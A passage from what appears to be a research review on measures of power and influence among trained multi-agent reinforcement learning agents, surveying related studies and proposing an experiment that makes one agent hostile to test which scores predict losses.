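A short literature search found no study that computed several of these power measures on the same trained agents or checked whether a score predicted later harm. The closest studies compare related quantities.

Jaques and colleagues calculated influence, speaker consistency and instantaneous coordination for the same agents, which communicated by messages. Agents trained for influence coordinated strongly only at steps where influence was at least average. The scores therefore agree to some extent, which is unsurprising because they all depend on agents' actions or messages and none measures what one agent could take from another. Being influenced also correlated with earning more, which relates a score to an outcome, but that outcome was a benefit, and no agent later turned hostile.

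Wei and colleagues reported total reward, total labour and the equality of each for the same groups, but none of these numbers measures how much one agent depends on another.

*Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* comes closer to testing a score against a loss. Its method learns which agents' actions it can replace with random ones while changing the team's reward as little as possible, and treats the agents it seldom selects as important. It runs the original team 500 times to estimate the reward without any replacements. The method learns its scores from the change in reward, so a match between the scores and that change would not be independent evidence that the scores predict harm.

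A proper comparison would calculate every measure on a set of trained agents, then make one agent hostile and let the others keep learning. Researchers could then check which scores best predicted the other agents' losses, both immediately and after those agents had adapted. Cleanup would be a good first test, because agents there depend on cleaners that may hold no apples. The experiment should include attacks that last many steps, since the ten-step Gatekeeper game suggests that one-step adversarial power would do worst on these.
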